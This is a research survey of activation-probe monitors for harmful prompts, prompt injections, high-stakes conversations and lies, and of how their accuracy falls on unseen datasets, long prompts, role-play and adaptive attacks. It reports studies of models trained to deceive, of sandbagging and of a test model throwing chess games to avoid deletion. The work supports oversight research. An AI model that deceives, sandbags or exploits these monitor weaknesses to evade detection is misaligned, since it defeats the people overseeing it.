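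The pooled AUROC compares scores from 17 separately trained probes. If one probe's scores are generally lower than another's, the pooled figure falls even when each probe ranks its own test prompts perfectly. Such shifts may account for some of the 8.4 points, but they can't explain all of them, because the AUROC within single datasets that contain both classes went as low as 0.655.

Two other features of the test make the gap look smaller than it is. About a tenth of the prompts, all of them benign, have exact duplicates in another dataset, so a "held-out" dataset can contain prompts from the training data. A held-out dataset may also closely resemble one of the other 16. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, recall on the pair fell from 71% to 45%.

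Choosing a threshold is even harder, because the best one ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets and an operator facing new traffic doesn't know which applies. With the threshold set for a 3% false positive rate on the benign datasets, recall ranged from 54% to 88% depending on the kind of attack. At a 0.4% false positive rate, it ranged from 12% to 46%.

A probe that performs much worse on new datasets can still be the better monitor for some attacks. At the same 3% false positive rate, Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, caught 97% of harmful requests, while the probe caught 64%. But the probe caught 56% of jailbreaks and 60% of indirect injections, compared with 29% and 27% for Llama Guard.

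### Looking for shortcuts in the probe's weights

Fomin used a sparse autoencoder to see what the probe relies on. This second network rewrites an activation as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero. For Llama-3.1-8B, the list has 131,072 entries, called features, and about 47 are active at each token. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept, such as toxic roleplay.

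A linear probe trained on these features gives feature *j* a weight *w*(*j*). Retraining without dataset *i* gives a new weight *w*(*j*, −*i*). The feature's retention is

*r*(*j*) = min over *i* of *w*(*j*, −*i*) / *w*(*j*)

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 when all datasets are present, 1.9 without the first, 2.1 without the second and 0.06 without the third. Its retention is 0.06 / 2.0 = 0.03, because nearly all of its weight depended on the third dataset. Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By that rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts on Llama, and 22 of 50 were on Gemma. The Llama count would be 7 with a cutoff of 0.3 and 28 with 0.7.

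A feature can have low retention without being a shortcut, because retention measures how much the feature depends on a dataset. Mosscap, a dataset of attempts to extract a password, was the largest source of shortcuts on Llama, with 6 of the 14. A feature that represents password extraction would lose much of its weight without Mosscap, but a monitor for such attacks should use it.

Removing all 14 shortcut features only lowered the average AUROC on the mixed datasets from 0.867 to 0.866, because other features compensated for them. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the drop in performance on new datasets.

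A second analysis trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time with autoencoder features and 89.1% with raw activations, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among 18 datasets. Eleven of the 17 datasets in the main test are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so knowing that a prompt came from one of them is enough to know its label. A probe could therefore label these prompts by recognizing their dataset, though it may not do so.

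In the more informative experiment, Fomin removed the 16 directions in activation space that best identify the dataset. Performance on new datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points overall, compared with 0.02 when random directions were removed. This suggests that the 16 directions carried some relevant information, since removing only irrelevant information should have improved performance. Detection of one set of email injections improved by 21 points, while detection of InjecAgent fell by 34.

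Other standard remedies did little better:

- Training the probe's representation against an adversary that tries to identify the dataset gained 0.4 points, with unstable results.
- Reweighting the training prompts by dataset size or attack category lost 0.5 to 1.0 points.
- Balancing the classes changed almost nothing.
- Zeroing the shortcut features on Gemma gained 0.7 points.

A small neural network did worse than the linear probe on new datasets, with an AUROC of 0.841. Most of these remedies depend on separating a prompt's origin from its maliciousness. That is hard even in principle for a dataset like Mosscap, because its prompts are recognizable largely by their attempts to steal a password.

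### Probes for high-stakes conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) were much more optimistic in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They studied probes meant to detect conversations in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences, whether or not anyone means harm. This includes a request for help with illegal chemical dumping, but not a question about a school compost heap.

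The researchers used GPT-4o to write about 8,000 training messages. It first produced pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, that shared a subject area and kinds of people. It then wrote a message for each situation in a specified tone, language, length and style. The researchers removed ambiguous messages and messages containing words that revealed the label, such as "emergency" and "minor". They trained the probe on activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B. The probe computes a weighted average over all tokens, and training sets both the weights and the scoring direction.

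The six test sets came from other sources and included medical notes, doctor-patient dialogues, social media posts about mental health, and prompts written to provoke harmful replies. Their average length ranged from 23 to 804 tokens, compared with 99 for the synthetic messages. The probe's mean AUROC on these sets was 0.916, compared with over 0.99 on synthetic test data. At a 1% false positive rate, the probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best language model prompted for the same task caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the probe is too weak to be a standalone monitor where false alarms affect users, but that it makes a good first filter because it uses about a millionth as much compute as a prompted language model.

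Some of the probe's mistakes resemble those that Wang and colleagues found. It flagged a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency". Jokes and phrases like "responsible money laundering" could lower the scores of serious requests.

McKenzie and colleagues report that 32 labelled examples from the target dataset raise the mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 raise it above 0.97. An operator who can label a few hundred real conversations may gain more from that than from any of the remedies in Fomin's study, though it won't help against a kind of misuse that nobody has seen yet.

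### Why the verdicts differ

McKenzie and colleagues and Fomin report nearly the same drop in AUROC on new datasets, from above 0.99 to 0.916 and 0.912 respectively. McKenzie and colleagues call this robust generalisation, while Fomin calls the original figure an overestimate.

Wang and colleagues' results look far worse partly because they measured accuracy at a fixed threshold, which is the same as recall when every prompt is harmful. The choice of metric can make a large difference. On HarmBench, Fomin's Llama probe caught 43% of prompts at a threshold of 0.5, while a similar probe in the later *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) had an AUROC of 0.81. Wang and colleagues' probes may also have ranked prompts better than their recall suggests, but that would help an operator little, because the threshold has to be set before the new prompts arrive.

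The training data matter too. On AdvBench, with the same model and layer, Wang and colleagues' probes caught 42% or 15% of harmful prompts, depending on the training set, while Fomin's caught 91%. All three figures are recall at a fixed threshold, so the metric can't explain the difference. Fomin used about a hundred times as many training prompts, from 16 sources including HarmBench, but the comparison doesn't show which of these advantages mattered most. On HarmBench itself, the extra data helped less, raising recall from 29% or 8% to 43%.

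McKenzie and colleagues' success is probably due more to matching the two classes in their training data than to filtering out telltale words. Word cues seem to have survived the filter, since the researchers report that a word-counting classifier reached 88.9% accuracy on the training data. Both classes came from the same generator, in the same mix of tones and styles, so a probe could gain little from learning to recognise a source. When the researchers trained on one language, tone, length or style and tested on another, accuracy barely changed.

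McKenzie and colleagues' task, detecting high-stakes situations, may also be easier. Checkervarty's probes also handled new topics better when detecting high-stakes situations than when detecting harmful replies. Someone asking about a chemical spill has no reason to disguise the stakes, whereas the author of a jailbreak tries to disguise the request. McKenzie and colleagues also removed ambiguous cases from their test sets and used GPT-4o to label both the training and the test data. A probe that had learned GPT-4o's particular idea of high stakes would therefore score higher for it. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o's labels about 87% of the time, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

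### Asking the model to classify the prompt first

Wang and colleagues made one more observation, and it suggests a remedy. When they simply asked three of the models whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in each of four datasets, including AdvBench and HarmBench. The models could evidently recognise harm that the probes missed. (Asking has limits as well. In Fomin's tests, Llama-3.1-8B as a judge caught 86% of harmful requests but 7% of indirect injections.)

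Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, combined prompting with probing. Working at OpenAI with a version of GPT-4o, they placed each passage in a template ending with a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" and trained a probe on the activation at the end of the template. This "prompted probing" beat ordinary probing, especially when training data were scarce or when the test passages differed from the training passages in language or chat format. However, it requires the model to process the whole passage a second time.

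David and Fomin used a setup that needs less computation and tried to find out which part of the instruction matters. A language model keeps a cache of intermediate results for the tokens it has already processed. Monitoring software can add a short instruction after the user's message, read the activation at the end of the instruction, then discard the instruction and let the model reply from the saved cache. The monitor does not change the reply and adds about 29 tokens of processing.

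They compared several such suffixes under LODO testing on 13 datasets, nine of which contain malicious prompts. One suffix was an instruction to start the response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. Another used the same wording with the meaningless classes "A" and "B". Two controls did not request a classification. One was an instruction to read the message carefully, and the other was a statement that the ocean covers most of the planet. The table shows the change from a probe with no suffix, averaged over the nine datasets with malicious prompts.

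| Suffix | AUROC, Llama-3.1-8B | AUROC, Gemma-4-12B | AUROC, Qwen3.5-9B | Recall at 1% FPR, Llama | Recall at 1% FPR, Gemma | Recall at 1% FPR, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact about the ocean | −0.1 | +1.3 | +0.1 | – | – | – |
| "Read carefully" | −0.4 | +0.6 | +0.8 | −9.1 | +17.3 | +4.7 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +2.7 | +1.2 | −8.4 | +17.6 | +4.2 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +3.2 | +0.6 | +19.6 | +24.2 | +4.5 |

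On Llama and Gemma, the meaningless labels improved the ranking about as much as the real ones. David and Fomin infer that the gain comes from asking the model to classify the prompt, whatever the criterion. The instruction may make the model gather what it has computed about the whole prompt into the final activation, where a linear probe can read it. The A/B suffix contains no words about attacks, so its improvement can't come from trigger words in the instruction.

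The two suffixes give similar AUROC but different recall at a strict threshold. On Llama, naming the real labels in the suffix raised average recall from about 31% to 51%, while the A/B suffix lowered it to 22%.

The inference about classification is less certain than the table suggests. On Llama, asking the model to classify the message's grammar raised AUROC by 2.0 points, but asking it to classify the length lowered AUROC by 1.6. With probes that combine all token positions, as production monitors often do, the controls did nearly as well as the classification suffixes. Averaged over four such probes on Llama's last layer, AUROC was 92.8 points without a suffix, 94.3 with the fact about the ocean and 94.6 with the malicious/benign instruction, so most of the gain came from adding any text.

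David and Fomin also offer a geometric explanation. On Gemma, the direction from benign to malicious prompts differs greatly between datasets, and adding a suffix makes these directions more similar. But any suffix, even the fact about the ocean, produced most of this effect on Gemma. On Llama, the directions already transferred well without a suffix, yet Llama had the largest gain in the table, so something else must explain that gain.

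### Shortcuts in every dataset, and attackers

Leaving out a dataset exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on that dataset. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found a shortcut that also works on held-out applications. They studied probes that check what an AI agent reads from its tools, using a benchmark that simulates a bank, an office workspace, Slack and a travel service. The usual test compares moments when the agent has just read an injection with other moments from the same attacked runs. A classifier that used no activations, only seven numbers describing the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.96 on applications absent from its training data. The shortcut works on these applications because the benchmark places injections at predictable points in all four.

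Kale and Vishwanath paired each attack with a "clean twin", the same moment of the same task without the injection. They also built look-alikes, in which a harmless notice is formatted like an injection. In new applications, ordinary probes flagged a median of 70% of the twins and 94% of the look-alikes. Adding such cases to the training data as negatives cut these figures to 6% and 10%.

Detection did not improve as much. In new applications, the AUROC for distinguishing attacks from their twins rose only from 0.90 to 0.92, and the share of plainly worded injections flagged at the default threshold fell from 95% to 58%. Training on matched examples is a good way to teach a probe what to ignore, but a less reliable way to teach it to recognise attacks in new settings. Wang and colleagues' harmless rewrites could similarly teach a probe for harmful requests what to ignore.

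These datasets also contain no prompts that an attacker has adjusted to get past the probe under test. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that a probe with an AUROC of 0.933 blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 that an adaptive attack had modified.

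## Held-out dataset tests of probes for truth and deception

Lies are harder to label than harmful requests because whether a reply is a lie depends on what the model represents as true, which nobody can look up. Researchers therefore mostly produce lies by telling a model to deceive, then test whether a probe trained on those lies also detects lies that arose in other ways.

### Simple training data and realistic tests

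Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues got the most encouraging result. They trained a probe on simple factual statements, each preceded by an instruction to play an honest or a dishonest person. They cut off the last few words of each statement, which would have made its truth or falsehood obvious, so the probe had to rely on how the instruction had changed the activations. The probe was a logistic regression at layer 22 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, and they scored each reply by averaging over its tokens.

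The test scenarios were very different from the training data. In one, the model plays a stock trader who has acted on an illegal tip and must account for the trade to a manager (80 honest replies and 91 deceptive ones). In another, it answers exam questions either properly or deliberately badly (sandbagging), with 512 honest replies and 420 deceptive ones. The probe almost always scored deceptive replies above honest ones, and it caught at least 95% of the deceptive ones with its threshold set for a nominal 1% false positive rate on ordinary chat.

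The ranking has held up better than the threshold. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce the published recall only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the released code. The method as described averages the token scores within each reply and picks the threshold that 1% of replies exceed. The code instead took the 99th percentile of token scores pooled across all replies, so long replies counted for much more than short ones. If short harmless replies tend to have high averages, more than 1% of replies will exceed a threshold set that way. Correcting the calibration lowered recall on a set of role-playing lies from 96% to 73% but left the AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, unchanged.

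In all of these tests, a prompt encourages the model to deceive. A monitor for hidden goals would have to catch a model that lies because of its training, with nothing in the conversation telling it to.

### Lies that come from training

Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters to make 13 versions, each trained to have a hidden belief or habit and to deny it. One version assumes that the user is a woman. It translates "I went to the bakery" into French with feminine endings, but when asked, it replies that it has no information about the user's gender. The researchers kept only conversations in which the model mentions the belief in its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before its answer), because otherwise a false denial might be a trained reflex and not a lie.

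They refitted the Goldowsky-Dill probe to each model and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed. Guessing gives 0.5. The median was 0.85 on lies prompted from the original models and 0.52 on lies trained into the models. AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe could still rank lies above honest answers to some extent, but the threshold set on ordinary chat was wrong for these conversations.

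A control experiment suggests that the probe fails on this kind of lie whether or not the model was fine-tuned to tell it. When the researchers gave an ordinary Qwen model the same secret about the user's gender in its prompt, the probe did no better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.68.

Another probe reads the activation at the yes or no after the model is asked "did you lie in the last message?" Its balanced accuracy was 0.85 on the prompted secret but a median of only 0.65 on the trained-in lies, so the fine-tuning probably did cause this probe's failure, unlike the previous one's.

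The best detector was another language model that read the whole transcript, including the chain of thought. Its balanced accuracy was 0.82, but the comparison favours it because the researchers had selected conversations whose reasoning revealed the lie. They also created the trained-in lies by having a model imitate its own prompted behaviour, so lies that arise in ordinary training could be harder or easier to detect.

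### Who wrote the training responses

Failures like these are often attributed to off-policy training lies, which the model did not produce spontaneously. In *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, Kirch and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters by training probes for eight behaviours, including deception, sandbagging and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), on responses generated in four ways, some on-policy and some off-policy.

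How the training responses were generated could greatly affect a probe's performance, but the size of the effect depended on the behaviour. Moving to a new subject domain reduced performance more, with the largest drop for deception. The paper recommends training on off-policy responses from the right domain over on-policy responses from the wrong one. If a probe trained on off-policy data generalised to responses in which the model had an incentive to misbehave, it tended to generalise to on-policy data too. On that basis, the paper predicts that deception and sandbagging probes trained on off-policy data may fail in real monitoring.

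A test on a "new domain" can change several things at once. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, separated these changes for probes that judge whether a medical answer is correct. They had a language model rewrite each of 500 exam questions as a textbook passage, a patient's question, a clinical note and a casual message. Probes trained on the textbook style, in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, lost about 0.10 AUROC on the other styles. AUROC fell by about 0.03 on unfamiliar medical specialties, and by 0.12 and 0.21 on two other collections of medical exam questions. Reformatting the questions in those collections to match the training set showed that format did not explain the loss.

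The comparison slightly favors the results on style. For each style, the researchers reported results from the layer that did best on that style's test data, but for new collections they kept the layer they had chosen on the original collection. Several layers did about equally well, though, so this can hardly explain a twofold difference. The probe also did no better than asking the model whether the answer was correct and using the probability it gave to "Yes".

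The harm from a mismatch is easiest to see when a detector's output is used in training. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, studied a scheme in which a linear probe checks pairs of candidate replies. An expensive, reliable judge rates the replies that the probe flags, and a cheap judge that favors plausible lies over the truth rates the rest. The developer then trains the model on these ratings. When the probe's training data and the replies came from the same dataset and the threshold caught 99% of lies, undetected deception in the final model fell from 34% at 1 billion parameters to 14% at 405 billion.

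Training the probe on a different dataset could raise its false positive rate to impractical levels. The researchers had fixed the share of lies caught, so poor transfer appears as more false positives. In the extreme case, a probe that separates lies from honest replies no better than chance must flag 99% of honest replies to catch 99% of lies, which sends nearly every reply to the expensive judge.

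The obvious remedy, training on the monitored model's own lies, is hard to do. Hollinsworth and colleagues prompted their model to lie and kept only the replies that a second model confirmed were lies. They acknowledge that the result isn't strictly on-policy, because the model was following an instruction that will be absent in deployment. The difficulty was worse in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), where one team had to find out which of several models were underperforming on purpose. To train a probe on those models' own answers, the team needed some that it knew were honest attempts, but at the start it couldn't be sure the models were trying on any task. It used transcripts from a weaker model instead. But a weak model does badly even when it tries, so the "honest" half of the training data may itself have looked like underperformance.

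### Rankings that reverse

A probe can score below chance on data unlike its training data. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, built sets of true and false statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fictional worlds and ethics. On Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of these sets worked well on the others. They also built a set of "expectation-inverted lies", in which a prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and a true or false statement follows. Since the user expects falsehoods, a true statement counts as the lie. A probe trained on this set had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary statements, where chance is 0.5.

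The labels explain only part of this reversal. If the activations still encode whether a statement is literally true, training on inverted labels teaches the probe to classify true statements as lies, and it will do the same on other datasets. But a probe that tracked literal truth regardless of the prompt should also have a very low AUROC when trained on ordinary statements and tested on the inverted lies. Such probes scored about 0.55, close to chance, so the instruction to be dishonest must also change how the model represents the statements.

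In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B with statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". At layers 4 to 10, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of the original kind, but their AUROC on the negated statements was close to 0. From the middle layers on, probes trained the same way worked on both kinds.

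A probe that detects whether the city and the country belong together would behave this way. Paris and Australia don't match, so the probe would classify the negated sentence as false, although the sentence is true. The measurements fit this account. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and a direction that ignores negation explained about 10%. At layer 12 the two directions explained equal shares, and in later layers the second dominated. A developer who tested only on statements without "not" would have had no reason to avoid layer 7.

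A reversed monitor is worse than chance. Suppose that the scores of lies and honest replies follow bell curves of equal width. An AUROC of 0.28 then means that the average lie scores 0.82 standard deviations below the average honest reply. At a threshold that flags 1% of honest replies, the reversed monitor catches about 0.08% of lies, while random guessing catches 1%. The reversed monitor's alarms also send human reviewers to honest replies, and averaging its scores with those of a working monitor partly cancels out the working monitor's signal.

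Flipping the probe's sign would fix this, but the operator would need labelled examples of the new lies to discover that the predictions were reversed. The flipped probe would then misclassify the statements it used to get right.

### Remedies and the data they use

Researchers disagree about why probes fail and how to fix them. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) attributes the failures to narrow training data. Its probes for the Gemma 3 models had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data, but their performance collapsed when the style of the text changed. Adding varied styles to the training data restored the mean AUROC to 0.979–0.983 on styles left out of training. The gain was similar at 4 and 27 billion parameters, so larger models had only appeared harder to probe because of the training data.

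This success used no data from the target, but the target differed from the training data only in style. The same paper found that probes failed to transfer between domains of deception, and it rejected the idea that a single direction represents deception.

Ying and colleagues think that general directions exist but that training on one domain fails to find them. When they trained one probe on all of their domains together, including sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies, it did about as well on each domain as the best specialised probe. Because they used labelled examples from every domain in the test, the result shows that a single direction can work for all of them, but not that a developer could have found it before seeing the last domain.

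They also found a measure that predicts almost exactly how well a probe transfers. For a probe with weights *w*₁ from one dataset and a probe with weights *w*₂ from another, it is

*w*₁ᵀ Σ *w*₂ / √[(*w*₁ᵀ Σ *w*₁)(*w*₂ᵀ Σ *w*₂)]

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Suppose that the weights are (1, 3) and (1, −3), and that the test activations vary only in the first coordinate. The ordinary cosine between the two weight vectors is −0.8, which suggests that the probes nearly contradict each other. But their scores rise and fall together on every test input, and the measure above is 1. Across pairs of datasets, it accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

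The high figure is less surprising given that the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. A probe whose scores agree with those of a probe trained on the target data will do well on that data. Computing the measure requires a probe trained on labelled target data, so we can use it to explain a failure afterwards but not to predict one for an unknown kind of lie.

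Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, blame the directions a probe has to choose from. They trained probes on role-playing lies in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on three of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' datasets. The plain probe had an AUROC of 0.87 when the trader had to confirm an earlier story, 0.71 on the trader's first report and 0.61 on sandbagging. They then proceeded as follows:

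1. Compute the principal components of the training activations. These are mutually perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Keep the first 100.
2. Try each component alone. Train a probe on the role-playing data using that component, and measure its AUROC on part of the target data.
3. Keep the best component, add whichever other one improves the AUROC most, and continue until no addition gains more than 0.001.
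4. Test the final probe on the rest of the target data.

The search selected 8 to 15 components. The AUROC rose to about 0.93 on the trader's report and 0.83 on sandbagging, nearly matching probes trained on the target itself. The weights came only from role-playing data, but the choice of components used target labels, so Yoo and Skapars rightly present these figures as an upper bound.

In a version without target data, a language model read the training examples at the two extremes of each component and rated how likely the contrast was to carry over to other situations. A probe restricted to the 19 top-rated components had an AUROC of 0.88 on the trader's report, closing 78% of the gap between the plain probe and the upper bound. On sandbagging it reached only 0.66 and closed 25%. The results are promising for a method that uses no target labels, but they come from one model and one training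 set, and the gain was smallest on the test least like the training data.

Asking the model to judge a statement can also help probes transfer. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on two-step arithmetic transferred only weakly to facts about cities when the model simply read the statements, but reached an AUROC of 0.96 when a prompt first asked the model to judge them. The prompt did not lead to good transfer on harder tasks, such as checking how many of five listed cities are in Germany. David and Fomin similarly found that asking a model to classify a prompt makes probes for malicious prompts transfer better.

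The table shows which of these remedies used labelled data from the target.

| Remedy | Source | Labelled target data? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add varied writing styles | *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* | No | AUROC 0.979–0.983 on unseen styles |
| Train on all domains together | Ying and colleagues | Yes | About as good as the best specialised probe in each domain |
| Search for 8–15 components | Yoo and Skapars | Yes, to choose components | Sandbagging AUROC from 0.61 to 0.83 |
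| Let a language model choose 19 components | Yoo and Skapars | No | Sandbagging AUROC from 0.61 to 0.66 |
| Ask the model to judge the statement first | Poulis and colleagues | No | AUROC 0.96 from two-step arithmetic to city facts |

For new kinds of deception, the largest gains came from methods that had been given labelled examples of that kind. More varied training data do not reliably make up for a lack of such examples. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) provides more diverse pairs of honest and deceptive instructions. When Cooney and colleagues trained on them, the median balanced accuracy over 31 models fell from 0.84 to 0.81. The effect varied widely between models, with accuracy rising from 0.84 to 0.92 on one Qwen model and falling from 0.95 to 0.82 on a closely related one.

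*Building Better Deception Probes* recommends designing a probe for each threat instead of a universal detector. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* reports that the instructions used in training explain 70% of a detector's performance, and that targeting specific types of deception improved accuracy by an average of 20% across ten scenarios. This approach is sensible when an operator knows which lies to expect, but it offers little protection against other kinds.

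### Directions that change during a conversation

All of these remedies depend on a good direction keeping its meaning after a developer has found it. Lampinen and colleagues showed that the meaning can change even within one conversation. In their first demonstration, a user tells the model that today is "opposite day" and asks for opposite answers. Within a few turns, the factual and non-factual answers to basic science questions had swapped sides along the factuality direction.

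The researchers therefore added opposite-day conversations to the training data, which gave them a direction that survived this particular trick. They measured how well it separated answers with the margin

Σ [φ(*q*, factual answer) − φ(*q*, non-factual answer)]

where φ is the probe's logit and the sum runs over the test questions *q*. A negative margin means a reversed ranking. After the conversation about the model's own consciousness, the margin for questions on that subject was negative, as it was after another conversation in which the model extols the power of chakras (energy centres in the body, according to some spiritual traditions) and ends up describing itself as a god. Training on one way of turning the answers around had not protected the probe against another.

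The model's answers changed as well. Gemma 3 27B answered 78% of the chakra questions correctly in an empty conversation and none after the chakra conversation. It still answered 95% of general science questions correctly, and the margin for these stayed positive. An operator who checked the probe mid-conversation with a few ordinary facts would therefore have found nothing wrong.

Lampinen and colleagues attribute the change to role-play. In a script where two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the representation swung back and forth with each speaker. A science-fiction story on the same theme, which the model had supposedly written at the user's request, had much less effect. A final turn in which the model criticised its own earlier claims undid part of the chakra shift. The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and largely absent in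 the 4-billion-parameter one, so it may be a by-product of larger models adapting better to context.

It is debatable whether this counts as a probe failure, because the direction may be correctly tracking what the model would assert in its current role. But a monitor that used it to protect users from false claims would still pass the false ones and flag the true ones. The researchers tried only a handful of conversations. Questions about a model's consciousness also have no agreed answer, though this is less of a problem for the chakra questions.

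Steering can go wrong in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction in the activation just before the answer that predicts whether the model will say "Yes" or "No". In an empty conversation, steering along this direction made "Yes" more likely. After the chakra conversation, the same steering made "No" more likely, which is possible because its effect on the output varies with the context. After the consciousness conversation, it still worked as intended. A developer who had tested the vector only in that long conversation would have wrongly concluded that long conversations don't disrupt steering.

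A direction that works for detection may also steer poorly. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B along several directions while it compared right and wrong answers to 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one domain of truth raised the odds of the right answer by about 5% on average, while the general direction, which detects falsehood across all domains, lowered them by about 7%. Both effects are small. The researchers suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which has little bearing on factual questions.

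### Lie detectors that are not probes

A linear probe is a very simple classifier, so a more powerful one might learn what lies have in common. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* by fine-tuning the model itself. They also used on-policy lies, which the model generates itself, and this removes the usual concern about training data.

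One dataset contains about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models in 12 settings. In one setting, a chess program learns that its operators will delete it if its rating gets too high, then picks a bad move. In another, a drug company's spokesperson has to explain a recall. The researchers first asked each question neutrally to record what the model believed, then asked it again under pressure and looked for a contradiction. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models on about 5,000 examples to answer "Did you lie?", training on half of the types of lie and testing on the other half.

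The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training, but levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking the model without any fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and further training did not close the gap. Combining more datasets didn't help either. The detectors transferred between similar settings, such as two in which the model claims to lack an ability, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

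Detectors other than probes can therefore transfer poorly too, even when they can use every layer of the model and the model itself told the lies. Hopkins and colleagues did not train probes on the same data, so their experiment doesn't show that the two kinds of detector fail for the same reason.

Some of the measured failures on new kinds of lie are probably due to faulty labels, which no detector can match perfectly. A GPT-5 judge with access to the correct answers overturned about a quarter of the original labels. A model playing a spokesperson may not represent its statements as lies, and a model that explains its answer may have no access to the answer's real cause. In such cases a detector can succeed in training only by learning to recognise the setting. Cooney and colleagues found similar labelling problems in a public test set of lies told under pressure, where an automated check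 disagreed with 34% of the answer labels in the lying examples and 13% in the honest ones.

Asking a larger model whether it had lied worked much better. Qwen3-235B identified its own lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 without fine-tuning, although its context often included the instructions that had prompted it to lie. A model trained to hide something could also lie when asked. Gemma models showed a mild version of this problem, answering "Did you lie?" less accurately than they judged the same transcript when it was presented as another AI's.

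## Tests of monitors built for Gemini and Claude

The probes in the last two sections were research prototypes that were never deployed to customers. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have also published evaluations of probes that they developed for products. These probes must work on real traffic, on prompts as long as several novels, and on models that the developer keeps updating.

### Google's training and test data

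Kramár and colleagues built probes to flag requests for help with cyber-attacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Attackers and defenders ask much the same questions about cybersecurity, and both sound like ordinary programmers, so false alarms are hard to avoid.

The training set had about 3,200 examples. Nearly all were short, and only 41 were multi-turn attacks. The researchers used three kinds of input only for testing: long prompts, published jailbreaks, and attacks from automated red-teaming, in which a language model rewrites a harmful request to get it past the defences. They also took the benign training and test prompts from different Google products. The benign test prompts were all coding requests, while the benign prompts used to set the threshold included no coding.

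To set the threshold, the researchers minimised a weighted average of error rates on a separate validation set. False alarms on ordinary benign prompts had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on benign security questions 2. The validation set contained only ordinary benign prompts and short attacks, so in effect the threshold minimised

(50 · FPR + 5 · FNR) / 55

This rule allows up to ten more missed attacks per hundred if that avoids one more false alarm per hundred. It also means that no long prompt influenced the threshold.

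### Four ways to combine token scores

A probe receives one activation per token but has to produce one score per prompt, and the rule for combining the tokens is called pooling. In the simplest probe, token *j* gets a score *s*(*j*) = *w*·*x*(*j*). In the more elaborate ones, a small neural network first transforms the activation into *y*(*j*). The token's score is then *v*·*y*(*j*), and it also gets an importance *a*(*j*) = exp(*q*·*y*(*j*)), where training sets both *v* and *q*. For a prompt of *n* tokens, the pooling rules are:

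- Mean pooling: (1/*n*) Σ *s*(*j*)
- Attention pooling: Σ *a*(*j*) *s*(*j*) / Σ *a*(*j*)
- Maximum pooling: the largest *s*(*j*)
- Rolling-window pooling: the attention-pooled score of every run of ten consecutive tokens, and then the largest of these

(The elaborate probes usually do this ten times in parallel, with different values of *v* and *q*, and add up the results.)

An invented example shows what happens when a prompt gets longer. Each harmless token scores −1, a harmful passage has 20 tokens that score 6 each, and the threshold is 0. Attention gives each harmful token 100 times the weight of a harmless one. The last column shows a harmless prompt in which one stray token, with the same weight as the others, scores 6.

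| Pooling | Harmful passage in 100 tokens | Harmful passage in 100,000 tokens | One stray token in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.40 | −0.999 | −1.00 |
| Attention | 5.73 | −0.86 | −1.00 |
| Maximum | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Rolling window | 6 | 6 | −0.30 |

Mean pooling detects the passage in the short prompt but misses it in the long one. Attention pooling also misses it in the long prompt, because the passage's 20 tokens, with an importance of 100 each, total 2,000, while the harmless tokens total 99,980. A probe trained only on short prompts never needed a larger ratio between the importance of harmful and harmless tokens.

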